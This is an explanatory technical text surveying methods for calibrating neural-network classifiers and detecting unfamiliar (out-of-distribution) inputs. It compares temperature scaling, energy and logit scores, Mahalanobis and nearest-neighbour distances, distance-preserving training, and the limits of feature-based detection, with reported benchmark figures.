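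Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the larger networks of their time were badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy. They attribute this to training: once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them. Training can therefore make the probabilities worse while it improves the labels. This happened late in one run on CIFAR-100, when the error on the test images fell from 29% to 27%.

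### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, is to divide all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_C / T))

C is the number of classes. The network's weights stay fixed. To choose T, a program tries values on labelled examples held out from training and keeps the one that maximizes the sum of the log probabilities of the correct labels. This takes a fraction of a second. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

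Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This doesn't change their order, and softmax preserves that order, so the hard label stays the same even when it is wrong. In the toy network with logits of 3 for A and 1 for B, a temperature of 2 changes the logits to 1.5 and 0.5. A's probability falls from 88% to 73%, but the label is still A.

With two classes, temperature scaling can't change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more classes, the order can change. For example, an input with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 79%, and one with logits of 3, 2 and −8 has 73%. At a temperature of 10, the first drops to 38% and the second only to 45%. The best temperature for calibration may therefore not be the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

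This small change has a large effect on familiar data. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. The ECE of a classifier of newsgroup articles fell by only about half, from 8.0% to 4.1%. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a similar drop for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, from 4.2% to 1.1%. However, Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the later inputs come from the same source as the training data.

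### Scores that keep the size of the logits

Other researchers accept that the classifier's output contains a useful warning but think softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which is part of that warning. In the toy network, the feature vectors (1, 0), (1.5, 0.5) and (10, 9) all give A a probability of 88%, although A's logits are 2, 3 and 20.

The simplest alternative, often called MaxLogit, uses the largest logit and treats a low value as a warning. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends it for classifiers with many classes. If two breeds of dog look alike, a clear photograph of one may produce a high logit for both. Softmax then splits the probability between them, so the confidence drops to about 50% even though the picture is familiar and the largest logit is still high.

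With few classes, the difference is small. On CIFAR-10, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives average AUROCs of 0.902 for the largest logit and 0.901 for confidence. The largest logit is still a common baseline on ImageNet. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that some of the other high logits are also informative, and report that combining them with the largest reduced FPR95 by 6.73%.

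Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into one number, which they call the energy. With the temperature set to 1, it is

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C))

A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. When one logit is much larger than the rest, −E is close to that logit. For the toy network's three feature vectors it is 2.13, 3.13 and 20.13. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how energy relates to confidence:

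log(confidence) = largest logit + E

Familiar inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy. The logarithm of the confidence is the sum of these two values, so they partly cancel, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes confidence a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs than either value alone. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 picture and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but negative energies (−E) of 11.19 and 7.11.

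"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares the highest class probability with an energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using six sets of unfamiliar images. At a commonly used threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, an average of 51% of unfamiliar images were also accepted using the class probability, and 33% using energy. Across all thresholds, energy was only slightly better. Its average AUROC was 0.919, compared with 0.909 for the class probability, and it was lower on two of the six sets, including close-ups of textures (0.852 compared with 0.885).

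Liu and colleagues also claim that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data, because training lowers the energy of training examples. This seems too strong to me as a general guarantee, since the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities.

Adding the same amount to every logit of an input changes its energy but not its loss. The score can also fail, as it does in the toy network. Of the three feature vectors, (10, 9) is by far the furthest from A's mean, yet it appears the most familiar by both largest logit and energy. These scores help when unfamiliar inputs have small feature vectors, as Wang, Vaze and Han found they tend to, but mislead when the vectors are large.

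Extra training can matter more than the choice of score. Liu and colleagues also trained the network further on a large collection of unrelated images. The share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar fell to 8.5% with a softmax-based version of this training and to 3.3% with an energy-based one. But this loses part of the original appeal, because it requires collecting the extra images and retraining the network.

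### Calibration after a shift

The most serious objection to relying on the class probability is that a temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong for other data. If blur makes a classifier's accuracy fall faster than its confidence, the classifier needs a higher temperature for the blurred images, but we can't detect this from the clean held-out images.

Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They compared a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the ECE across all the damaged versions, a quarter of which had an ECE above the upper quartile.

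| Damaged test set | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but much less than on familiar ones. On corrupted data from online advertisements it made calibration slightly worse, with a median ECE of 11.3% against 9.7% for the plain network. The ensemble did best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger number. But getting the warning from five networks takes about five times as much computation as getting it from one.

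All these tests use covariate shift, where a correct label still exists. When the input belongs to a class absent from training, every label is wrong, and ECE adds little information. Ovadia and colleagues instead trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

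A defender of the class probability can reply that a warning only needs to rank likely errors below likely correct answers. This is partly right, but a good ranking doesn't help someone who reads "90%" as a 10% risk of error.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Guo's and Ovadia's results come from networks that are now old. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined later designs. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), it found that they were better calibrated and more robust to shift, notably the vision transformers. Hekler and colleagues compared three older designs, including ResNet, with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The newer models had all been trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet.

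On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the vision transformer.

On damaged pictures, the newer models' accuracy fell but their ECE improved. Damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident model and at first improves that of an underconfident one. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test photographs, where the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

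The improvement comes partly from underconfidence offsetting overconfidence. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence, so it can leave the overconfidence with nothing to offset it. At the two highest levels of damage, it increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. For ConvNeXt, it improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Even so, the recalibrated newer models had a lower ECE than the recalibrated older ones under severe shifts.

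The pattern did not hold for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the test images, the ECE rose as accuracy fell, as it had for older networks. They suspect that the robustness on ImageNet comes from extensive training on similar pictures, although they didn't test the possible causes separately.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied changes that occur in practice, such as a new scanner, a different way of staining tissue or another location. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models adapted from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data, were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch. After a further test, the researchers attributed this to the earlier training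 rather than the models' size.

Recalibration still helped these models, especially when the researchers fitted the temperature on familiar images plus pictures of textures, about one for every ten familiar images. The textures had nothing to do with the task, yet adding them improved calibration after a shift, even for medical images. It often worsened calibration on familiar data. It also failed for ensembles, where ordinary temperature scaling of each network before averaging worked better.

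*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests that large-scale training alone doesn't solve the problem. It tested foundation models for geospatial images, with temperatures fitted on clean images. At a middle level of added cloud, one model had an ECE of 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after. For current vision models, the gap has narrowed on everyday photographs and several practical tasks, but a user can't assume that it has narrowed for a particular kind of image.

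Roschewitz and colleagues also tried a method that adjusts the temperature for each input according to its distance from stored training examples. It improved calibration substantially on mammograms, made it worse for some combinations on tissue slides, and changed little on many of the other tasks.

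## The view that distance to the training data must be measured separately

Class probabilities show which class fits an input best, but not whether any class fits it well. In the toy network, the feature vectors (1.5, 0.5) and (10, 9) both get an 88% probability for class A, although the second is about 12 units from A's mean. On this view, a classifier needs a second number that measures how far an input is from the training data.

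The two vectors get the same probability because they are equally far from the decision boundary, the line on which A and B are equally probable. In the toy network, this line is where the two features are equal, and both vectors are about 0.7 units from it. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary networks behave this way in general. Their confidence depends on distance from the decision boundaries, and an input can be far from a boundary and also far from every training example.

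They also work out how a classifier should use the second number. They imagine a game in which the classifier states its probabilities and nature then picks the most damaging labels for unfamiliar inputs. For several common ways of scoring probabilities, the classifier's best strategy is

p(class j) = P(familiar) × pⱼ + P(unfamiliar) × 1/C

Here pⱼ is the probability learned from the training data, C is the number of classes, and P(familiar) is the chance that the input comes from the training source. Suppose the toy network's softmax output gives A 88%, but the input has only a 30% chance of being familiar, which softmax does not measure. The best answer for A is then 0.3 × 88% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 61%.

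I think this argument convincingly shows the need for a second number, but is less convincing about how to use it. Unfamiliar inputs usually aren't chosen to make the classifier fail. A cartoon goldfish looks unfamiliar but is still a goldfish, so moving its probabilities towards an even split discards a label that may well be right. An even split is also wrong for a picture of a new class, because none of the listed classes is correct.

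### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a distance score that works with an already trained network. A program runs the training set through the network once and computes two things from the feature vectors:

1. The class mean μⱼ of each class.
2. A shared covariance matrix Σ. This is a table of how much each feature varies around its class mean, and how much each pair of features varies together, averaged over all training examples.

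For a new input with feature vector h, the program then computes a value for each class:

dⱼ = (h − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μⱼ)

The smallest of these values is the OOD score. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, rescales each deviation by how much the training features vary in that direction. Each value is a squared Mahalanobis distance, a measure statisticians have used since the 1930s.

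Suppose the toy network's training features have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second, and the two features vary independently. The formula then divides the squared difference in the first feature by 0.25 and in the second by 0.01, and adds the results. Two vectors at the same plain distance from A's mean, (2, 0), get very different scores:

| Feature vector | Plain distance to A's mean | dⱼ for A | dⱼ for B | OOD score | Confidence |
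|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 425 | 1 | 99% |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 25 | 241 | 25 | 95% |

The first vector is one standard deviation from A's mean and the second is five. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, about 95% of familiar inputs would have a squared distance below 6. A detector with that threshold would accept the first vector and reject the second, even though the network's confidence in the second is 95%.

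Lee and colleagues justify the score by starting from a known result. If every class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities are exactly a softmax of linear scores, which is what a linear head computes. They infer that the features of a trained softmax network might be Gaussian too. But this reverses the implication, since a linear head can also work well on non-Gaussian features.

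Their main evidence is that labelling test images by the smallest dⱼ was about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. That supports using class means to choose a label, but it doesn't show whether the size of the smallest distance is a reliable warning.

The original results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much the additions to the basic score improved detection. For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of SVHN images it rejected. Confidence rejected 32.5%, the plain Mahalanobis score 54.5%, and the full method 96.4%. The full method changed each image slightly to lower its distance, which helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and combined distances from several layers of the network.

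The researchers tuned the full method on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the same unfamiliar source as the test. Real users seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs they will encounter. When the researchers instead tuned the method on familiar images and deliberately altered copies of them, the share of SVHN pictures it caught fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, which was still better than the 20.3% caught using the network's confidence.

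### Distance to the nearest training examples

A class mean is a crude summary if the class contains several distinct groups, such as goldfish in bowls and goldfish in ponds. The alternative is to measure distance to individual training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the k-nearest-neighbour search described earlier, but as a warning instead of a classifier:

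1. Divide each training image's feature vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Store all these vectors.
3. For a new input, normalise its feature vector in the same way and find the distance to its k-th closest stored vector. This distance is the OOD score.
4. Set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images.

The method doesn't use the neighbours' labels, and it needs no unfamiliar images to set the threshold. The choice of k has to suit the size of the training set. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

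Skipping the first step, normalisation, raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted by 61 percentage points in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without normalisation, familiar images could therefore be further from their neighbours than unfamiliar ones were from theirs.

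The score can be interpreted as a measure of density. If the k-th neighbour is close, many training examples lie near the input. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a threshold on this distance gives the same decisions as the best possible detector that uses the estimated density. One assumption is that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the parts of feature space where familiar inputs are rare. This simplifies the proof but seems unlikely to hold for real networks, which may place unfamiliar pictures among the familiar ones.

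### Assumptions, memory and speed

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms one cluster and that all clusters have the same shape, while the k-NN score assumes no particular shape. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they weren't Gaussian, which favours k-NN in principle. The Mahalanobis score can still be useful when its assumptions are wrong, because it relies on summaries computed from many examples, which are less affected by a few unusual ones.

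The two methods also need very different amounts of storage. The sizes in this table are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, assuming four bytes per number. The times are the ones Sun and colleagues measured per image, including 7.0 milliseconds for the network's own computation.

| Score | What the program stores | Size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and a covariance matrix | about 25 MB | 35.8 ms |
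| k-NN, all training images | 1.28 million feature vectors | about 10.5 GB | 10.3 ms |
| k-NN, random 1% | about 12,800 feature vectors | about 105 MB | 7.0 ms |

Using 1% of the training images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, worked as well as using all of them, which makes memory less of an obstacle.

The slow time for Mahalanobis distance is surprising, because once the matrix is ready, scoring an image on the final features takes about six million multiplications, while comparing it with every stored vector takes more than two billion. The measured times probably depend more on the software and the implementation of the Mahalanobis score than on the formula.

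In 2022, k-NN also seemed clearly better at detection. Averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images, a ResNet-50 using the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 87.4% of them, and the same network using k-NN accepted 54.7%. Even then, results on smaller images were mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, k-NN accepted fewer unfamiliar images on average (29.2% against 37.9%), but the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five test sets. On SVHN, for example, the Mahalanobis score accepted 9.2% and k-NN accepted 28.0%.

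The training method also made a large difference. Sun and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive learning, which directly trains a network to place images of the same class close together. With this network, k-NN accepted only 38.5% of the unfamiliar images.

### Why feature length matters

At ImageNet scale, the Mahalanobis score was among the best detectors for some networks and among the worst for others that classified equally well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of images checked to contain none of the ImageNet classes. Using the score, one transformer accepted 31.3% of these images as familiar and the other accepted 58.2%, although the second was the more accurate classifier.

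They trace the problem to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the vectors in a class would all have similar lengths, because random variations largely average out across a thousand dimensions. In the transformer that did badly, lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. The spread also differed from class to class, so one covariance matrix couldn't fit them all.

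As a result, the score partly measured the length of the feature vector. Images with short vectors got low scores and were treated as familiar, even when they were not. The method could therefore fail on very easy cases, such as a plain black picture, which has a short feature vector because it produces little activity in the network.

The repair is to divide every feature vector by its length, as k-NN does, before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the score. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, and it improved the average result for 41 of the networks. The mean share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The transformer that had accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images accepted 31.3% after normalisation. It had also failed on 10 of 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as noise, and now failed on none.

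Two of the three exceptions were transformers trained with a particular recipe, and their vectors already had well-behaved lengths. The third was a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, the same as PyTorch's current copy. Its average got slightly worse, from 49.5% to 52.0%, but its result on NINCO improved.

The normalised Mahalanobis score also beat k-NN on all 44 networks, which reverses the earlier ranking. For the ResNet-50 just mentioned, even the original Mahalanobis score did better than k-NN. It accepted 49.5% of unfamiliar images, while k-NN accepted 67.8%. Sun and colleagues had found the opposite for a ResNet-50 with 75.1% accuracy. The test sets overlap only partly, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests the better formula depends on the network's training.

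Normalisation can, in principle, discard useful information. In the toy network, it makes the vectors (0.1, 0.1) and (1.5, 1.5) identical, so the difference between "neither pattern" and "both patterns" disappears again. However, Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images tend to have short vectors in only some ready-made networks. In those networks, this tendency harms the original Mahalanobis score, which treats short vectors as familiar.

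Normalisation largely repairs the instability, but detection is still far from solved, since the repaired score accepts about a third of unfamiliar images on average. The shared covariance also still fits some classes better than others. A perfect fit would spread the wrongly rejected familiar test images evenly over all 1,000 classes, but for one transformer they came from only 634 classes before normalisation and 728 after it.

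### Feature collapse

Both scores measure distance between feature vectors. If the network gives an unfamiliar picture the same feature vector as a familiar one, no formula applied to that vector can distinguish the two pictures. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this feature collapse. It differs from neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of training examples from the same class bunch together.

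Proponents of this view illustrate it with a small artificial problem. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually between about −3 and 3. Apart from a little random noise, the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so the best classifier ignores x₂. In the input (1, 1000), x₂ is far outside its usual range, but a network that has learned to discard x₂ gives this input the same features as (1, 0).

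Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ stands for. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about the abnormal value. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training labels can't show which case applies, because ignoring x₂ gives the best accuracy in both.

One remedy is to limit how much the network may change distances. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, and h and h′ are their feature vectors, the network should satisfy

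L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h − h′‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

with L₁ between 0 and 1 and L₂ above 1. For instance, if L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2, two inputs that are 10 units apart must have feature vectors between 5 and 20 units apart. The lower limit rules out feature collapse. The upper limit keeps small, meaningless changes in the input from moving the feature vector a long way. Mathematicians call this two-sided limit the bi-Lipschitz condition.

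The distance d is hard to choose. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes many pixel values but not its content, so distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two pictures are. Liu, Lin and colleagues want a distance that reflects meaning, and argue that the two limits usually encourage one. This is plausible, but the limits alone don't guarantee it.

A network that compresses its input also can't satisfy the lower limit everywhere. ResNet-50 turns 150,528 numbers into 2,048, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different inputs the same output. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on the same method, points out that real data usually occupies a much smaller set within the space of all inputs. A network could preserve distances within that set. But the unfamiliar inputs that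 the detector is meant to catch may lie outside it.

### Networks trained to preserve distance

Three methods change the network to make its feature distances more meaningful. Unlike an ensemble, each needs only one network and one pass per input.

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, is the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues. It replaces softmax with a separate closeness value for each class:

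Kⱼ = exp(−D²ⱼ / (2σ²))

D²ⱼ is the average squared difference between the input's features, after a learned transformation for class j, and a stored centre for that class. The constant σ sets how fast closeness falls as this difference grows. With σ at 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.01 gives a closeness of 0.61, and a difference of 0.1 gives less than 0.01. Unlike softmax outputs, the closeness values don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be near zero. The class with the highest value becomes the label, and if that value is low, it suggests the input is unfamiliar.

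To discourage feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty during training. The penalty is smallest when the sum of the closeness values changes at a rate of about 1 as the input changes, and it grows if the rate is much higher or lower. On "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, DUQ was certain near the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, while an ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between them. DUQ's results were clearly worse when the researchers penalised only rates that were too high.

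The researchers acknowledge that the penalty controls the rate of change in only one direction at each point, so the network could still ignore changes in every other direction. They found that the penalty worked in practice, but describe their explanation of why as speculative.

SNGP, the method of Liu, Lin and colleagues, uses spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the layer can't stretch any distance by more than a chosen factor. In networks such as ResNet, this also limits how much a block can shrink distances, because each block adds its input to the output of its layers. If those layers multiply distances by at most 0.5, their outputs for two inputs 10 units apart differ by at most 5, so the block's outputs are between 5 and 15 units apart.

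This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten such blocks, the two outputs could be anywhere from 0.01 to 577 units apart. Real networks also contain layers outside these blocks, such as the final averaging over positions, and the argument doesn't apply to them. The proof alone therefore guarantees very little for a deep network, though the limits may still improve the features.

SNGP also replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares a new input with the training examples using a similarity measure that decreases with distance. When the input is far from all of them, the similarities approach zero and the model's uncertainty rises to its maximum. An exact Gaussian process would take too much computation for a large training set, so SNGP approximates it with a fixed layer of random cosine functions followed by learned weights. The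 researchers report that its uncertainty estimates were competitive with an ensemble's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of requests to a chatbot, while its accuracy and speed stayed close to those of a single network. The chatbot result is some evidence that the approach isn't limited to images.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) makes the smallest change to the classifier. *probly* (2026) describes it as combining spectral normalisation with the block structure of a ResNet while keeping the ordinary softmax output. After training, DDU fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. A low density under these distributions is a sign that an input is unfamiliar, and widely spread softmax probabilities are a separate sign that it is ambiguous. In a classifier trained on handwritten digits, a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 could have a high density and evenly split probabilities,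 while a picture of a shoe should have a low density whatever its probabilities.

All three methods require control over training, so they can't fix a network that someone else has already trained. They can also reduce accuracy, because a good classifier ignores irrelevant differences, and a network that must preserve them has a harder task. The network can't learn from the data which differences will matter later, as the example with x₁ and x₂ shows.

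DUQ has proved difficult to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet didn't reach reasonable quality with the original penalty. The researchers got it to work by switching to spectral normalisation, choosing the settings carefully and at first starting from an already trained network. In one comparison on SVHN pictures, the resulting detector averaged 88.7, close to DDU's 89.6, but its margin of variation was 6.3 points, compared with 1.6 for DDU.

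### Training density as a predictor of error

A distance score could be useful even for familiar inputs if classifiers make more mistakes where training examples are sparse. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) derived a score from this idea and tested it in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*.

Each ReLU operation in a network is either on or off for a given input, depending on whether it receives a positive number. All inputs with the same pattern of on and off go through the same linear calculation, so the network consists of linear functions, one for each pattern. If many training examples share a pattern and are correctly labelled, the function for that pattern is probably reliable.

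In a deep network, however, nearly every new input has a pattern that no training example shares. The researchers therefore also count examples with similar patterns, giving less weight to those that differ in more positions. For a pattern i, this produces an estimated error and a density, which they combine into an upper limit on the expected error:

limit(i) = error(i) + (1 / density(i)) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

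Here error(i) is the weighted error on training examples with similar patterns, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Halving the density doubles the second term, so inputs in sparse regions get a high score even if the classifier labels the few examples near them correctly.

The limit is too loose to read as an error rate, which can't exceed 100%. The computed limits can be so large that the researchers take their logarithm. The limit also applies to the weighted average over similar patterns, not to the exact pattern of the new input. The experiments test whether the limit ranks inputs usefully.

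On familiar images, rejecting those with the highest limits raised accuracy on the rest. The researchers tested this with two kinds of network, VGG16 and ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 90.4% for VGG16 and from 72.9% to 90.2% for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 91–92% to 98–99%.

The gain of 20 points is an average over many thresholds, including strict ones that reject most images, so a user who rejects only a few images should expect a smaller gain. Even if VGG16 rejected 10% of the images and every one of them was an error, its accuracy on the rest would rise only to 78.2%. To reach 90.4% at a single threshold, it would have to reject at least 22%.

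The same experiment weakens the claim that density must be measured separately. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 89.5% for VGG16 and 91.6% for ResNet-50, and it is much simpler to compute than density. So closeness to the training data does predict accuracy on familiar images, but in this test the class probabilities predicted it about as well.

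Density helped more when the images were unfamiliar, at least for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-50, it separated SVHN images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.858 for entropy. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, entropy was slightly better, at 0.814 against 0.807.

Ji and colleagues also found that, for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar classes the score treated as reliable tended to be mammals and vehicles, which resemble several of the ten training classes. The score had a correlation of 0.51 with a rough measure of how new each class was in meaning, higher than any other method they tried. This supports the idea that feature distance can reflect content. But every label the network gives to pictures from unfamiliar classes is wrong, and the score is most likely to accept the pictures that most resemble the training data.

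## The view that a classifier's features cannot reveal unfamiliar inputs

Distance scores and probability scores are both computed from the feature vector of a network trained to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues think this is the mistake, because such training doesn't require the network to learn what separates its classes from everything else. The feature vector of an unfamiliar picture can therefore fall among those of some class's training examples. When it does, no formula applied to the feature vector can identify the picture as unfamiliar.

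On this view, a distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a probability score measures whether the choice of label is unclear, but the user wants to know whether the picture came from a different source. Pictures from a different source often do have unusual features or unclear labels, which is why the scores work at all. The dispute is over how often the scores are wrong about the source, and whether a better score or a better network could fix that.

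### Dogs among the cats

In the clearest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled about 95% of test pictures correctly. They then tested it on pictures of dogs. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require any feature that tells a cat from a dog, and the dogs' feature vectors almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The Mahalanobis score, the rescaled distance to the nearest class mean, separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

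Probability scores can fail in the same way. In one experiment, a small LeNet-5 network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Its confidence was nearly the same for dogs as for real trucks.

Dogs aren't hard to recognise, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes include dogs, learns to tell them from cats. But a classifier with only three classes is an extreme case. A network trained to separate ImageNet's thousand classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, must learn far more features, and some of those may also distinguish things it was never trained on.

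### What the features contain

Li and colleagues tested how much is missing from larger networks, using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They used three sets of unfamiliar images: Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and ImageNet-OOD (classes from the larger ImageNet collection that don't overlap in meaning with the thousand training classes). For each network and image set, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar feature vectors, then measured its AUROC on held-out vectors. They call this classifier an oracle because it trains on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet, which a real detector doesn't have.

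If familiar and unfamiliar pictures occupy the same region of feature space, every score computed from the features makes errors there. The oracle was trained to tell the two groups apart, so its remaining errors estimate this overlap. On ImageNet-OOD, it could not separate them cleanly. Li and colleagues call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error.

A linear oracle doesn't set a strict upper limit on how well other scores can perform, because it can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar vectors form clusters on both sides of an unfamiliar cluster, no flat boundary separates them, but distance to the familiar class means does. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible score. The proxy seems fair, since all six real scores they compared with it on ImageNet-OOD performed worse than the oracle for every network.

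The overlap accounts for only part of the error. Other features do distinguish the unfamiliar pictures, but a distance score combines them with many features that don't. Suppose unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one direction and not at all in 99 others. In that one direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1 for familiar inputs and 10 for unfamiliar ones. Over all 100 directions, the averages are 100 and 109, but the squared distances for familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 14, so the difference is hard to see.

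Li and colleagues measured this effect with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

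Designers can't choose directions this way for a deployed detector, because the choice requires the unfamiliar images. They also can't rely on directions chosen on one test set, because those may hurt detection on others. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two published scores, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only familiar data. On the transformers, they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score and sometimes did worse.

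### Unclear labels are not unfamiliar inputs

Probability scores are also less reliable when a familiar picture has an unclear label. Many ImageNet photographs show several of the listed objects, and human annotators accept more than one label for them. The networks were less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones, and probability scores separated the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

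The opposite error also occurs with the category of striped patterns in Textures. The ImageNet networks were about as confident about these patterns as about familiar pictures, and every probability score that Li and colleagues tried on them did little better than guessing.

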